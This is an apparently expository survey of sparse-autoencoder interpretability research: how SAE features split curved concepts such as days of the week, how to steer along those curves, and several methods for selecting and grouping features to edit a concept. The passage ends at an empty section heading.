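The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs allow 50 or 100 active features per token, but everything else in the activation shares that allowance, so the day of the week is not guaranteed the two it needs. Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of a limited allowance on artificial activations in 768 dimensions, each the sum of four concepts. An SAE with 64 active features, or about 16 per concept, used about 32 features to represent a 16-dimensional concept. With 32 active features, or about 8 per concept, it used 647 and explained only 47% of the variance within that concept, down from 93%. Four-dimensional concepts took about 8 features in both cases, since even the smaller allowance was enough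 for them.

A penalty on the sum of strengths encourages extra directions even when the allowance is large, for the same reason that it favored the combined dog feature over separate animal and dog features. The researchers prove that adding any other direction within the subspace to the basis lowers the loss if values fill a whole sphere and the penalty weight is not too large. The proof doesn't cover SAEs that keep the $k$ largest strengths.

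In Mistral 7B, an ordinary SAE had 77 features that were active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens. The 12 that contributed most around the ring of months supplied only 28% of the 77 features' activity on month names, so editing those 12 would leave most of that activity in place. A subspace-aware SAE, which learns groups of directions, had 8 groups that met the same test, and two of them supplied 67% of the activity. The difference between 77 and 8 is smaller than it looks, because each group contains eight directions, 64 in total, and the ordinary SAE's dictionary was twice as large.

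The bound also requires the values to fill some patch of the sphere in their subspace. Every ring meets this condition, but a curve through a higher-dimensional space does not. Years arranged on a helix, for example, span three dimensions, but covering that curve may take far fewer directions than the three-dimensional bound suggests.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

The covering bound gives a minimum number of directions, but a person making an edit also needs to know how a trained SAE divides a shape among its features. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. In compact capture, a small fixed set of features $S$ rebuilds every point on the shape,

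$$\Big\lVert h_c - \sum_{i\in S} z_i d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where $h_c$ is the part of the activation that belongs to the concept, and $S$ has no more features than the shape's subspace has dimensions. In shattering, each feature covers its own region and the regions hardly overlap. In dilution, several features are active at every point, they overlap heavily, and no small set accounts for the whole shape.

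For days of the week, the three cases call for different edits:

| | Features for days | Active on Monday | To change Monday to Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | Two or three | The same small set as on other days, in different proportions | Reset the proportions |
| Shattering | At least one for each day | Monday's only | Turn off Monday's and turn on Thursday's |
| Dilution | Many | Several, some of them also active on Sunday or Tuesday | Change all of them together to their usual Thursday strengths |

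Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized procedure for choosing strengths would achieve compact capture if the dictionary contains directions that span the shape, reconstruction is good, and no two directions overlap too much. For a ring, the largest cosine similarity allowed between two directions is just under 1/3. A dictionary with 32 features spaced evenly around the ring fails this condition because neighboring features have a similarity of about 0.98. A trained encoder may also choose strengths less well than the idealized procedure.

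The researchers also made artificial data by combining 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, four at a time in 128 dimensions. Compact capture was best when the SAE kept about four features active. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared features, and with many more, redundant features were active at each point. Allowing more active features can therefore avoid the splitting that the covering bound forces, but still cause dilution. This complicates Peng and colleagues' finding that allowing more active features brought back missing parent features.

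For the test on a real model, they trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B:

- the standard type, with a penalty on the sum of strengths;
- JumpReLU, which sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero;
- TopK, which keeps the largest strengths on each token;
- BatchTopK, which applies that limit across a batch of tokens;
- Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

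The analysis included only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance, each with roughly 33,000 or 66,000 features. For each concept, the researchers picked features one at a time, always taking the one that explained most of what remained, and measured how well the chosen set rebuilt the shape. Reconstruction kept improving as the number of features rose well past the number of dimensions of each shape, then leveled off. If the dictionaries had captured the concepts compactly, two or three features would have brought reconstruction of a ring close to its maximum. The researchers conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute these concepts. The published curve averages over concepts and SAE types, so the result for a particular concept in a particular dictionary could be better or worse.

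Years are one such concept. The researchers plotted the strength of the top ten features against the year, producing what neuroscientists call tuning curves, which rose and fell smoothly and overlapped. In most SAEs, some features were active every ten years, following the last digit, and others carried information about the decade. Changing 1987 to 1992 would require editing both kinds. Changing only the last-digit features might give 1982, and always suppressing the feature for a final 7 would also affect 1977 and 1997.

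Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different types and found that individual features matched poorly, but on inputs from one concept the overall arrangement of the concept's values was very similar. Groups of features from different dictionaries can therefore describe the same ring even when their members do not correspond one to one. Finding the members of a group is harder. Bhalla and colleagues prefer to use statistics about which features are active together, rather than the similarity of decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues used.

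### Moving along the curve

Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with single features is often ineffective or brittle because these concepts lie along curves. Each feature points toward one part of a curve, so strengthening it pushes the activation in a straight line that soon leaves the curve.

On an ideal ring of radius 1 with one feature per day, neighboring days are 51.4° apart. Adding Tuesday's direction to a Monday activation gives the correct angle for a point midway between them, but a length of 1.80, far outside the ring. Ablating the Monday feature puts the activation at the center, equally far from all seven days. If dilution splits Monday's position equally between two features, swapping only one of them for an equally strong Thursday feature leaves an activation of length 0.22, close to the center.

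A fixed steering vector also cannot shift every day forward by the same number of days, because that requires rotating the plane. On this ring, adding the vector from Monday to Thursday moves Monday forward three days, but it moves Tuesday to a point outside the circle that is closest in angle to Thursday instead of Friday.

Leaving the ring may not always matter, though. Engels and colleagues placed Mistral's activation at points from the center of the day ring out to twice its radius, and the model's answers suggested that it uses the angle to determine the day. On that task, an activation of length 1.80 might work as well as one of length 1. An activation near the center is riskier, because a small disturbance there can change the angle completely. These experiments also replaced the rest of the activation with its average, so leaving the ring might matter more on ordinary text.

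Bhalla and colleagues followed the curve by sorting the values of a concept into 5 to 10 ranges, such as bands of temperature, and averaging the activations in each. They then connected each average to the next with a straight line and took 5 to 10 points along it. From each point, they subtracted the concept's overall average, then added the result to the activation of a prompt near the middle of the range. For temperature, the prompt ended in "which is", and they tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" through "chilly" and "warm" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly along the path, and similar experiments worked for the other concepts they steered, including colors and days.

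Short steps are a reasonable way to follow a curve. On the ideal ring, a straight step between neighboring days stays at least 0.90 of the radius from the center, while one from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the radius. Someone who only wants Thursday can jump directly to Thursday's average, so the route matters mainly for intermediate values, such as making a described day slightly warmer.

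Dalili and Mahdavi report similar results in Mistral. Moving activations around the rings for days and months changed the model's calendar predictions, and moving them along an age curve made "senior" more likely than "child".

This is good evidence that positions on the curve affect the output, but weaker evidence that edits have to follow the curve, because Bhalla and colleagues did not compare their path with single-feature edits or with one long straight line. They also moved the activation directly instead of changing a group of SAE features, and they measured the intended change but not side effects.

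The geometry is also provisional. Bhalla and colleagues use the word "manifold", the mathematical term for a smooth curve or surface, but they describe the usage as partly convention and partly hope. It is not known whether real activations meet the strict definition. Most of the concepts they tested vary continuously, and many of the prompts held almost everything else fixed, which makes a smooth shape much easier to see than in ordinary text. It is unclear how many concepts are like this. Dog breeds, for example, have no obvious order, and a separate direction for each might describe them well enough.

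## Choosing features for a concept named in advance

Suppose someone has specified "dog" with a hundred sentences about dogs, a hundred matched sentences about other animals, and a list of what must stay the same. They then have to pick a group of features from a dictionary of tens of thousands. The usual approach is to rank the features using the examples, then check how the top-ranked ones affect the output, because a feature can be a reliable sign of a concept and still have little influence on what the model writes.

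### Ranking features by contrast

Contrastive ranking runs both sets of sentences through the model, encodes the activations with the SAE, and compares each feature's mean strength on the two sets:

$$s_i = \bar z_i^{\,+} - \bar z_i^{\,-}.$$

A large positive score means the feature is more active when the concept is present, and a large negative score means it is less active. An edit may need to change features with negative scores too. Some versions of the score compare how often a feature is active rather than how strongly, or divide the difference by the feature's standard deviation.

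Here are some invented scores for "dog":

| Feature | On 100 dog sentences | On 100 sentences about other animals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Strength 4 on 90 | Inactive | 3.6 |
| Visits to the vet | Strength 2 on 40 | Strength 2 on 15 | 0.5 |
| Dachshund | Strength 8 on 3 | Inactive | 0.24 |
| Animal | Strength 5 on all | Strength 5 on all | 0 |

The vet feature ranks above the dachshund feature, although only the dachshund feature is about dogs. Better matching would fix the vet feature's score, which would be zero if the examples showed cats and horses at the vet as often as dogs. The dachshund feature ranks low because dachshunds are rare in the examples. Features that have absorbed part of a concept are often this narrow, so the examples should cover the different kinds of dog fairly evenly.

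### How many features it takes to detect the concept

The ranking does not show where to cut the list. A sparse probe, which is a classifier limited to $k$ features, can help. It computes

$$b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i z_i, \qquad |S| = k,$$

and predicts that the concept is present if the result is positive. The researcher fits it on some of the examples for $k = 1, 2, 5, 10$ and so on, then plots its accuracy on the remaining examples against $k$. If the curve levels off at three, three features are enough to detect the concept in examples like these.

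A simpler classifier has no weights and predicts "dog" whenever any chosen feature is active. In the example above, the dog feature alone has an F1 score of 0.947. If the three dachshund sentences are among the ten it misses, adding the dachshund feature raises the score to 0.964. Even if the vet feature then catches four more dog sentences, its 15 false positives lower the score to 0.915.

*Qwen-Scope* used this simpler rule to detect toxic text in 13 languages. For each language, its developers ranked features on 4,000 examples, half of them toxic, and tested the rule on another 1,000. At the best layer, the English classifier had an F1 score above 0.90 with no more than ten features, and most of that performance came from the first few. Ranking the features on a tenth of the examples would have worked nearly as well. But the English features worked less well on Arabic and Chinese, and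 worse still on Amharic. If performance levels off early, it may therefore only mean that the examples resemble one another.

Detecting a concept can also take far fewer features than removing it. If two features are both active on every sentence about dogs, the second adds nothing to the probe's accuracy, but ablating only the first leaves the second in place. Refitting the probe without the chosen features is one way to find such duplicates. If the probe is still accurate, other features carry the concept too.

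Changing a fact can take thousands of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used an existing optimization method to look for the smallest set that would make Gemma 2 2B name a different city's country when asked which country a city is in, while leaving facts such as the city's language unchanged. The method selected 12,900 of about 65,000 features in one sparse autoencoder and 2,828 in another of the same size. These sets had to work for many cities and countries, so changing the country of a single city might take far fewer.

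### Searching feature labels

Another way to find candidate features is to search their labels. To label a feature, a program collects the texts that activate it most strongly, and a language model briefly describes what they have in common. If the features already have labels, searching for "dog" takes seconds and requires no examples.

These labels describe what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature does to the output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that describes the two separately. For 215 of 250 features in Gemma 2 2B, both descriptions passed the researchers' tests, and for 70.7% of those features the two descriptions had different meanings. Most of the differing descriptions were still related. For example, one feature was active on text about tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. For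 7% of the 215 features, the descriptions had no clear connection. One such feature was active on the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

The 70.7% figure overstates how often a label would spoil an edit. It includes a feature that is active on trucks and promotes "load" and "freight", which might be acceptable in an edit about trucks. A language model also helped classify the pairs, and the researchers reviewed its decisions.

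Label search can also miss features that matter. A search for "starts with S" would not find the feature for the word "short" that had absorbed part of that concept. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a safety-related task in which researchers chose features by their estimated effect on the model's responses. Only four of the ten most influential features were strongly active on safety-related text, so a search for safety labels would probably have missed the other six. Labels are more useful for checking a ranked list, where they can show that a high-scoring feature is about vets rather than the intended concept.

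### Features that detect and features that promote

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. They give each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most directly promotes. They find these tokens with the logit lens, which normalizes the direction and multiplies it by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores.

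The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on its list. For the output score, the researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strengthen the feature by ten times the strength of the most active feature. They then take the highest-ranked token from the list and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank among all tokens and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the value of $P$ with the edit minus its value without it.

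One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, active on the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in a late layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it led the model to write coherently about a girl's hair. In a sample of 100 features per layer, input scores were high mainly in the first half of the model and output scores mainly in the last third. Few features scored high on both.

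The filtering step drops candidates with low output scores. Without filtering, a short generated text contained an average of 0.5–0.6 listed tokens. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the sampled features and raised the average for the rest by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average reached 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Some of the gain likely arose because the filter and the outcome measure use the same 20 tokens.

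A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark that pairs concepts with SAE features and has a language model grade the steered text for the concept, fluency and following instructions. The results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B were:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features without a filter, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
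| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as AxBench published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published scores with their filtered features. But compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering improved the score by a factor of only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out the concepts whose features failed the filter. If the only candidate feature for "dog" fails, that is a reason to look for another one, but filtering has not made "dog" easier to steer.

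The gain also did not appear in a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, when Liu, Li and colleagues tried the filter on 500 concepts. They were comparing it with their own filter, which did better, and they used a different grader and method of setting the strength. They accept that their result does not disprove the original one.

A single neutral prompt may be part of the problem. When Hoang and colleagues ablated the same feature in many contexts, it rarely changed the token scores in one consistent direction. The effects were especially scattered for features involved in copying a word from the prompt, presumably because they depend on which word the model is copying. Testing candidates on prompts like those in the specification is therefore safer.

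### Estimating the effect of the planned edit

The most relevant measure is the effect of the planned edit on the output that somebody wants to change. Running every edit would take too long, but gradients give an estimate. If $F(h)$ is that output, for example the log-probability of "dog", and the edit adds $\Delta$ to the activation, the first-order effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\big].$$

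Ablating feature $i$ changes the activation by $\Delta = -z_i d_i$, where $z_i$ is the feature's strength and $d_i$ is its direction. If a feature has strength 4 and the output rises by 0.05 for each unit along its direction, the estimated effect of ablation is $-0.2$. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient, which the researcher can use for every feature in the dictionary.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a small example of how a probe can be wrong about the effect of an edit. Suppose an activation contains two copies of the same number, $(x, x)$, and the model's output equals the second copy. A probe on the first copy predicts the output perfectly, so we might expect that raising the first copy by 1 would raise the output by 1, but the output would not change. The same error can occur whenever a dictionary spreads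 a concept over several correlated features, which is exactly when someone needs to choose a group of features to edit.

The researchers tested both approaches on four language models, with tasks such as recalling capital cities and doing arithmetic. Among single-feature ablations that changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe did worse than guessing partly because it used only the last token. It predicted no effect for features that were inactive there, and they counted those predictions as wrong.

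In every model and task, groups of up to ten features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on held-out prompts than groups chosen by correlation or probe weights. This is strong evidence against using a contrastive ranking alone. But a larger effect is not necessarily more specific. The gradient is also reliable only for fairly small edits. When the researchers strengthened features to five times their highest observed strength, most of the gradient's estimates were badly wrong.

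It therefore makes sense to find candidates by contrast and choose among them by their effect on the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps the 300 features with the largest difference in frequency, then discards those that hardly change the model's token probabilities. The second step counts any change, so it can keep features that move the output the wrong way. Measuring the change in the target output would avoid this.

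### Adding a feature's neighbors

A narrow feature such as the dachshund one may rank too low for an ordinary cutoff. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) try to recover such features by looking for ones with directions similar to those of the top-ranked features. They first checked whether the top $k$ features were the best choice. In Gemma 2 2B, they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from roughly the next hundred. Some of the resulting sets of 100 steered the model better than the top 100 did.

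Their method adds neighbors to any existing ranking:

1. Choose a group size $k$ and take the top $2k$ features as a pool.
2. Add the top-ranked feature to the group as a core feature, along with its $\beta$ nearest neighbors in the pool, measured by the cosine similarity of their directions.
3. Do the same for the next feature in the ranking, and continue until the group has $k$ members.
4. Multiply each neighbor's usual strength by its similarity to the closest core feature.

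With $k = 100$ and four neighbors per core feature, the group would have about 20 core features and 80 neighbors. The edit adds the directions of features associated with the wanted behavior, each at its mean strength, and subtracts those associated with the unwanted behavior. It multiplies a neighbor's mean strength by its similarity, so a neighbor with a mean strength of 5 and a similarity of 0.3 enters the edit with a strength of 1.5.

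The researchers combined this with four ranking methods and three tasks: making a model rely on the text in its prompt when that conflicts with what it has memorized, making reviews more positive, and making text less toxic. Across Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, the success rate improved in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. Seventeen of the gains passed a fairly lenient significance test ($p < 0.1$). Fluency hardly changed. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, 11 of 12 comparisons improved.

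The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was for detoxifying Llama 2 with features ranked by mean strength. The researchers had limited that group to 100 features because larger groups made the text deteriorate. Overall, the method seems to give a small but fairly consistent benefit.

The neighbors are less clearly pieces of the same concept. In the detoxification task, one core feature was labeled "expressions of strong frustration or anger", and its neighbors concerned profanity and strong negative emotions, with similarities of about 0.2. Another core feature, whose label concerned values in relationships, had a neighbor about programming errors with a similarity of 0.44. Among the published examples, the least relevant neighbors often had the highest similarities, so the method gave them more weight. The labels could be wrong, but similarity of direction alone is weak evidence that two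 features belong together. Later methods also use co-activation or a feature's role in a traced computation.

The search for neighbors is also limited to the top $2k$ features. A feature that has absorbed the concept on a single word may rank far below these, in which case the search will miss it.

### Decomposing a ready-made steering vector

An SAE can select the wrong features if it is given a steering vector that already works, for instance one from difference-in-means, and its active features are used as the group. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) gives two reasons for this.

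A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to encode activations, but a steering vector is a difference between activations. The SAE's encoder adds a constant to offset a component present in nearly all activations. For one feature in Gemma 2 2B, this component contributes a large negative value, and the encoder adds about 86 to bring the total close to zero. Subtracting one activation from another cancels the shared component, but the encoder still adds the constant, so the feature appears strongly active.

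The researchers demonstrated this with a steering vector for corrigibility, here meaning a model's willingness to accept changes to itself. They encoded this vector and a vector of zeros. The most active feature had a strength of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros, and the second most active had strengths of 36.3 and 35.9. The same two features were the most active for all seven behaviors tested, so they provide almost no information about any particular behavior. Making the steering vector longer does not restore the missing component.

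The second reason is that an SAE cannot give a feature a negative strength. A vector for corrigibility should reduce the features that are more active on the unwanted answers, but the SAE gives those features a strength of zero. Among the 100 features whose strengths differed most between wanted and unwanted answers, 44 to 58 were stronger on the unwanted ones, depending on the behavior.

Because an SAE can't give features negative strengths, it can also make an unrelated feature look important. Feature 14004 was active on the unwanted answers, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Its direction had a cosine similarity of $-0.82$ with that of feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of answer. Subtracting one unit of the first direction adds 0.82 to the vector's projection onto the second, so feature 3517 appeared active in the SAE's decomposition. An edit based on this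 decomposition would strengthen feature 3517 and leave feature 14004 unchanged.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the wanted and unwanted examples separately, then subtracting the feature strengths. The SAE then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. This is the same calculation as contrastive ranking, so anyone who still has the examples can skip the steering vector. The researchers had not yet tested whether an edit built this way works as well as the original vector. The method also involves two reconstructions, each with its own error.

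### When to stop adding features

Adding more features to a group does not always improve it. When Liu, Wang and Zou increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose quickly, then leveled off or fell. In a separate detoxification test, using ten times as many features lowered the success rate for all four ranking methods. It is therefore reasonable to add a feature only if it improves the effect on held-out examples without causing new side effects.

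Under this rule, candidates are added to the edit one at a time, starting with the one that has the best estimated effect. After each addition, the whole joint edit is tested on examples that weren't used in the ranking, to measure its effect on the target concept and on everything on the list to preserve. Suppose ablating the dog feature leaves 30% of held-out texts still mentioning dogs, and adding the dachshund feature reduces this to 22% with no other change. The dachshund feature is then kept in the edit. If adding the vet feature reduces the figure only to 21% and makes the model worse at writing about sick cats, the vet feature is left out.

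Groups of features used for steering should be compared at the same total edit size. Otherwise, a larger group may score higher only because it pushes the activation further, which increasing the strength on the original group would also do. A gain smaller than the variation between repeated runs should not count either.

Testing one feature at a time can end the search too early when features back each other up. If either of two dog features is enough to keep the model writing about dogs, ablating one alone has no effect, and the rule would reject both. Before rejecting a feature that the probe shows to be informative, it is worth testing it together with the features most similar to it or most often active alongside it. Each such test also makes the choice of features depend more on the held-out examples, so the final measurement needs another, unused set.

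## Grouping features by when they fire and what they do

Contrastive ranking compares features with labeled examples. Someone who has already found one dog feature can also look for other features that are active on the same text or change the output in the same way. This needs no examples of the concept, and it can reveal groups that nobody thought to look for.

Any method for grouping features combines a measure of how similar two features are with a rule for turning those similarities into groups. For example, when Engels and colleagues searched for rings, they measured the angle between decoder directions and put features in the same cluster if a chain of highly similar pairs connected them. The same rule could have produced quite different clusters with another measure.

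### Measures of similarity

Write $p_i$ for the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and $p_{ij}$ for the share on which features $i$ and $j$ are both active. There are six main ways to compare two features:

- Decoder cosine is the cosine similarity between the decoder directions $d_i$ and $d_j$. It requires no text, only the dictionary.
- Conditional co-activation is $p_{ij}/p_i$, the share of feature $i$'s active inputs on which feature $j$ is active too. The result usually changes if $i$ and $j$ trade places.
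- Correlation of strengths is the Pearson correlation between $z_i$ and $z_j$ over many inputs, so it depends on how strong the features are as well as when they are active.
- Pointwise mutual information is $\log \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i p_j}$. It is zero if the features coincide as often as chance predicts and positive if they coincide more often.
- An Ising coupling measures the association that remains between two features after accounting for all the others.
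- Effect similarity compares how the output changes when someone edits each feature.

These measures can give completely different results for the same pair. In the earlier toy example of text about animals, dictionary A had a separate direction for each concept, while dictionary B's dog feature had absorbed the animal direction.

| Animal feature and dog feature | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
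| Decoder cosine | 0 | 0.71 |
| Share of the dog feature's active inputs on which the animal feature is also active | 100% | 0% |

A method based on decoder cosine would group these two features only in B, and a method based on co-activation would group them only in A.

The choice of text also affects pointwise mutual information. In dictionary A, the animal feature is active on all of this text, so its score with the dog feature is zero. If the same text made up 1% of a larger collection and neither feature was active elsewhere, the score would be $\log 100$, or about 4.6.

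### Ising couplings

Two features may often be active together only because each tends to be active with a third. Suppose a vet feature is active in 10% of sentences. A dog feature and a cat feature are each active in 40% of those sentences and 2% of all others, independently of each other within each group. The dog and cat features are then active together in 1.6% of all sentences, nearly five times the 0.34% expected if they were independent overall.

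To separate direct from indirect associations, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which comes from physics. They reduce each feature to a state $s_i$, which is 1 if the feature is active and $-1$ if it is not, and model the probability of a whole pattern of states as

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The field $h_i$ represents feature $i$'s tendency to be active regardless of the others. A feature that is active almost everywhere therefore gets a large field and weak couplings, whereas a raw count of co-activations would make it seem related to every other feature. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be in the same state and negative if they tend to be in opposite states. It is zero exactly when the two are independent given the states of all the other features.

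In the vet example, the coupling between dog and cat is therefore zero. The coupling between vet and dog is a quarter of the log of their odds ratio,

$$J = \tfrac14 \ln \frac{0.4/0.6}{0.02/0.98} \approx 0.87.$$

The model removes the spurious link between dogs and cats but keeps a strong one between dogs and vets. Two features with a high coupling have a direct statistical association, but they may not belong to the same concept. A shared cause that no feature represents, such as the topic of a document, can also produce a coupling.

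Features that tile a concept, with each covering a different part, have negative couplings. For example, if the Monday feature is active on a token, the Tuesday feature almost certainly isn't. In compact capture, the same few features are active for every value of the concept, so their couplings are mostly positive. Dilution produces both positive and negative couplings, because features for the same part of the concept are active together and features for distant parts are not.

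Negative couplings are hard to estimate for rare features. If the Monday and Tuesday features are each active on one token in 10,000, they would coincide by chance only once in 100 million tokens. In a sample of ten million tokens, the Monday feature would probably never coincide with a feature for photosynthesis either. Among tokens that name a day, however, Monday and Tuesday would coincide by chance about 2% of the time, so if they never do, that is evidence of a negative coupling. It therefore makes sense to fit the model on text where the concept is common.

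### From couplings to groups

For $n$ features, an exact fit would require a sum over $2^n$ patterns. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this by fitting the model to predict each feature's state from the states of the others, with a penalty that shrinks poorly supported couplings. They then proceed as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every coupling, so that strong exclusion counts as much as strong co-activation.
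2. Run Louvain community detection, an algorithm that divides a network into groups with stronger links inside them than between them.
3. Check whether a few directions account for most of the variation in each group's strengths, as they should if the group describes a ring or some other simple shape.

The average sign of the couplings within a group indicates how the dictionary represents the concept. It is close to 1 for compact capture, close to $-1$ for shattering and nearer zero for dilution. The group's size is also a clue, since capture needs no more features than the shape has dimensions.

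On artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes best when the SAE had roughly 8 to 16 active features. With many more, the groups broke into fragments. Each shape appeared in one in twelve inputs, so the features were much more common than most features of a language model.

The method also found groups for temperature, colors and political bias in a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary of 32,768 features. It found another group that the researchers had not been looking for, about the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. These examples show that the method can find meaningful groups in a real model, but they don't show how often its groups are meaningful.

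A more basic difficulty is that dilution, unlike capture and shattering, should not give clear communities, and Bhalla and colleagues concluded that current SAEs mostly dilute these concepts. They describe grouping features after training as an unreliable workaround, but the best available until dictionaries learn whole shapes. Some newer dictionaries, including those in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), already select groups of directions together, so grouping afterward is no longer the only option.

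### How five measures compare

Bhalla and colleagues tested all six measures except effect similarity. They took three features each for colors, days and temperature, calculated the similarity of every pair, and looked for high values within each concept and low values between concepts. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most clearly, while decoder cosine and correlation of strengths did not separate them.

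This test is very small, since nine features make 36 pairs and only nine of those are within a concept. The researchers judged the result by looking at the pattern of similarities. The choice of features may also have biased the test against decoder cosine. In their reconstruction tests, the researchers selected features one at a time, which favors features with different directions. If they chose these nine the same way, low cosines within a concept would be expected.

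Engels and colleagues found their rings using decoder cosine, so it has some use. Conditional co-activation also worked, which implies that the three features for each concept were active on some of the same inputs.

### Components from a handful of prompts

The most direct test of whether co-activation groups work better than single features comes from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They used Gemma 2 2B with a dictionary of 16,384 features at each layer, and built groups that run through several layers:

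1. Run a prompt through the model. At each layer, keep every feature that is among the five strongest on at least one token.
2. Link a feature to one in the next layer if their strengths have a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt.
3. Drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text, along with any feature left without links.
4. Treat each set of features that is still connected as a component.
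5. Ablate each component and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

Usually only two or three components had a large effect. When prompted for the capital of China, the model gave Beijing a probability of 97%. After the researchers ablated the China component, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. When they ablated the component for capital cities instead, the probability of Beijing fell to about 6%, and "China" became one of the most likely next words.

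Correlation within a single prompt is a crude way to group features. The prompt about China used other countries in its three examples, so "China" appeared only once. If two features are each active only on that word, their correlation is 1, even if one represents China and the other Asia. A component may therefore contain much of what the model represents about a word rather than one concept. Such a component is useful for replacing China with Nigeria, but less useful for removing "is in Asia" while keeping everything else about China.

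The connection rule can loosen groups further, even when the threshold for each link is strict. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.62. After four such links, the correlation between the two ends can be negative.

#### Groups against single features

Deng and colleagues used three tasks that the model could do perfectly. The first was naming the capital, currency and language of ten countries, the second was translating 11 words into three languages, and the third was giving the synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalized form and first letter of eight verbs.

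To edit an answer, the researchers ablated the component for one concept in the prompt and strengthened the component for another. For example, in a question about China's language, replacing the China component with the Nigeria component should produce "English", and replacing the language component with the capital component should produce "Beijing". They used prompts worded differently from the ones used to find the components.

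| Change | Country facts, groups | Country facts, single features | Translation, groups | Verbs, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, word or verb | 96% | 83% | 75% | 48% |
| What the question asks for | 93% | 83% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 75% | 64% | 19% |

The researchers compared groups of features with the single feature that changed the model's output most when ablated. The groups did 10 to 15 percentage points better, so their other features seem to contribute. Still, one well-chosen feature was enough in at least three-quarters of cases.

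The comparison covers only country facts, which was the easiest task overall. It also doesn't equalize the total size of the edits, so part of the gain may come from pushing the activations further rather than from covering more of the concept. Editing a group of unrelated features with the same total strength would have helped separate these explanations.

With verbs, the method never made the model give a synonym, antonym or past tense instead of what the prompt requested, although it succeeded with first letters 81% of the time. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) may handle relations such as antonyms better than a fixed group of features. When they replaced other verbs with "sink" in past-tense questions, the model answered "sought" in one case and "slid" in another, so the "sink" component may have represented words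 that start with S.

#### Labels, manual choices and side effects

Feature labels were a poor guide to the components. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, some components for "beautiful" included features labeled as about Scotland, and some components for translation languages had labels about programming. Searching the labels for these concepts would have missed many of the features the researchers used.

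A program found the components, but people decided which ones represented each concept. For country facts, the researchers chose components whose ablation changed the answers in a sensible way. That didn't work for the other tasks, so they combined several components that seemed relevant and had large effects. For countries and translations, they then kept only what was common to different prompts. The success rates therefore reflect a fair amount of human selection as well as co-activation. The researchers think a simple program could make these selections, but they had not tested one.

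They measured specificity by ablating components from one task and checking the model's accuracy on all three tasks. For the task the components came from, they left out questions that involved the ablated concept or relation.

| Components ablated | Accuracy on country facts | On translation | On verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

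The country components were quite specific by this test, while the verb components damaged everything. But the test only checked whether performance on three short-answer tasks was preserved. Accuracy can also stay at 100% while the probability of the correct answer falls, and none of these tasks shows whether the model still writes normally.

The components for countries, words and verbs mostly began in the first layer, while those for languages and capitals were concentrated in later layers. An edit to one layer could therefore leave part of a component in place.

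### Families ordered from general to specific

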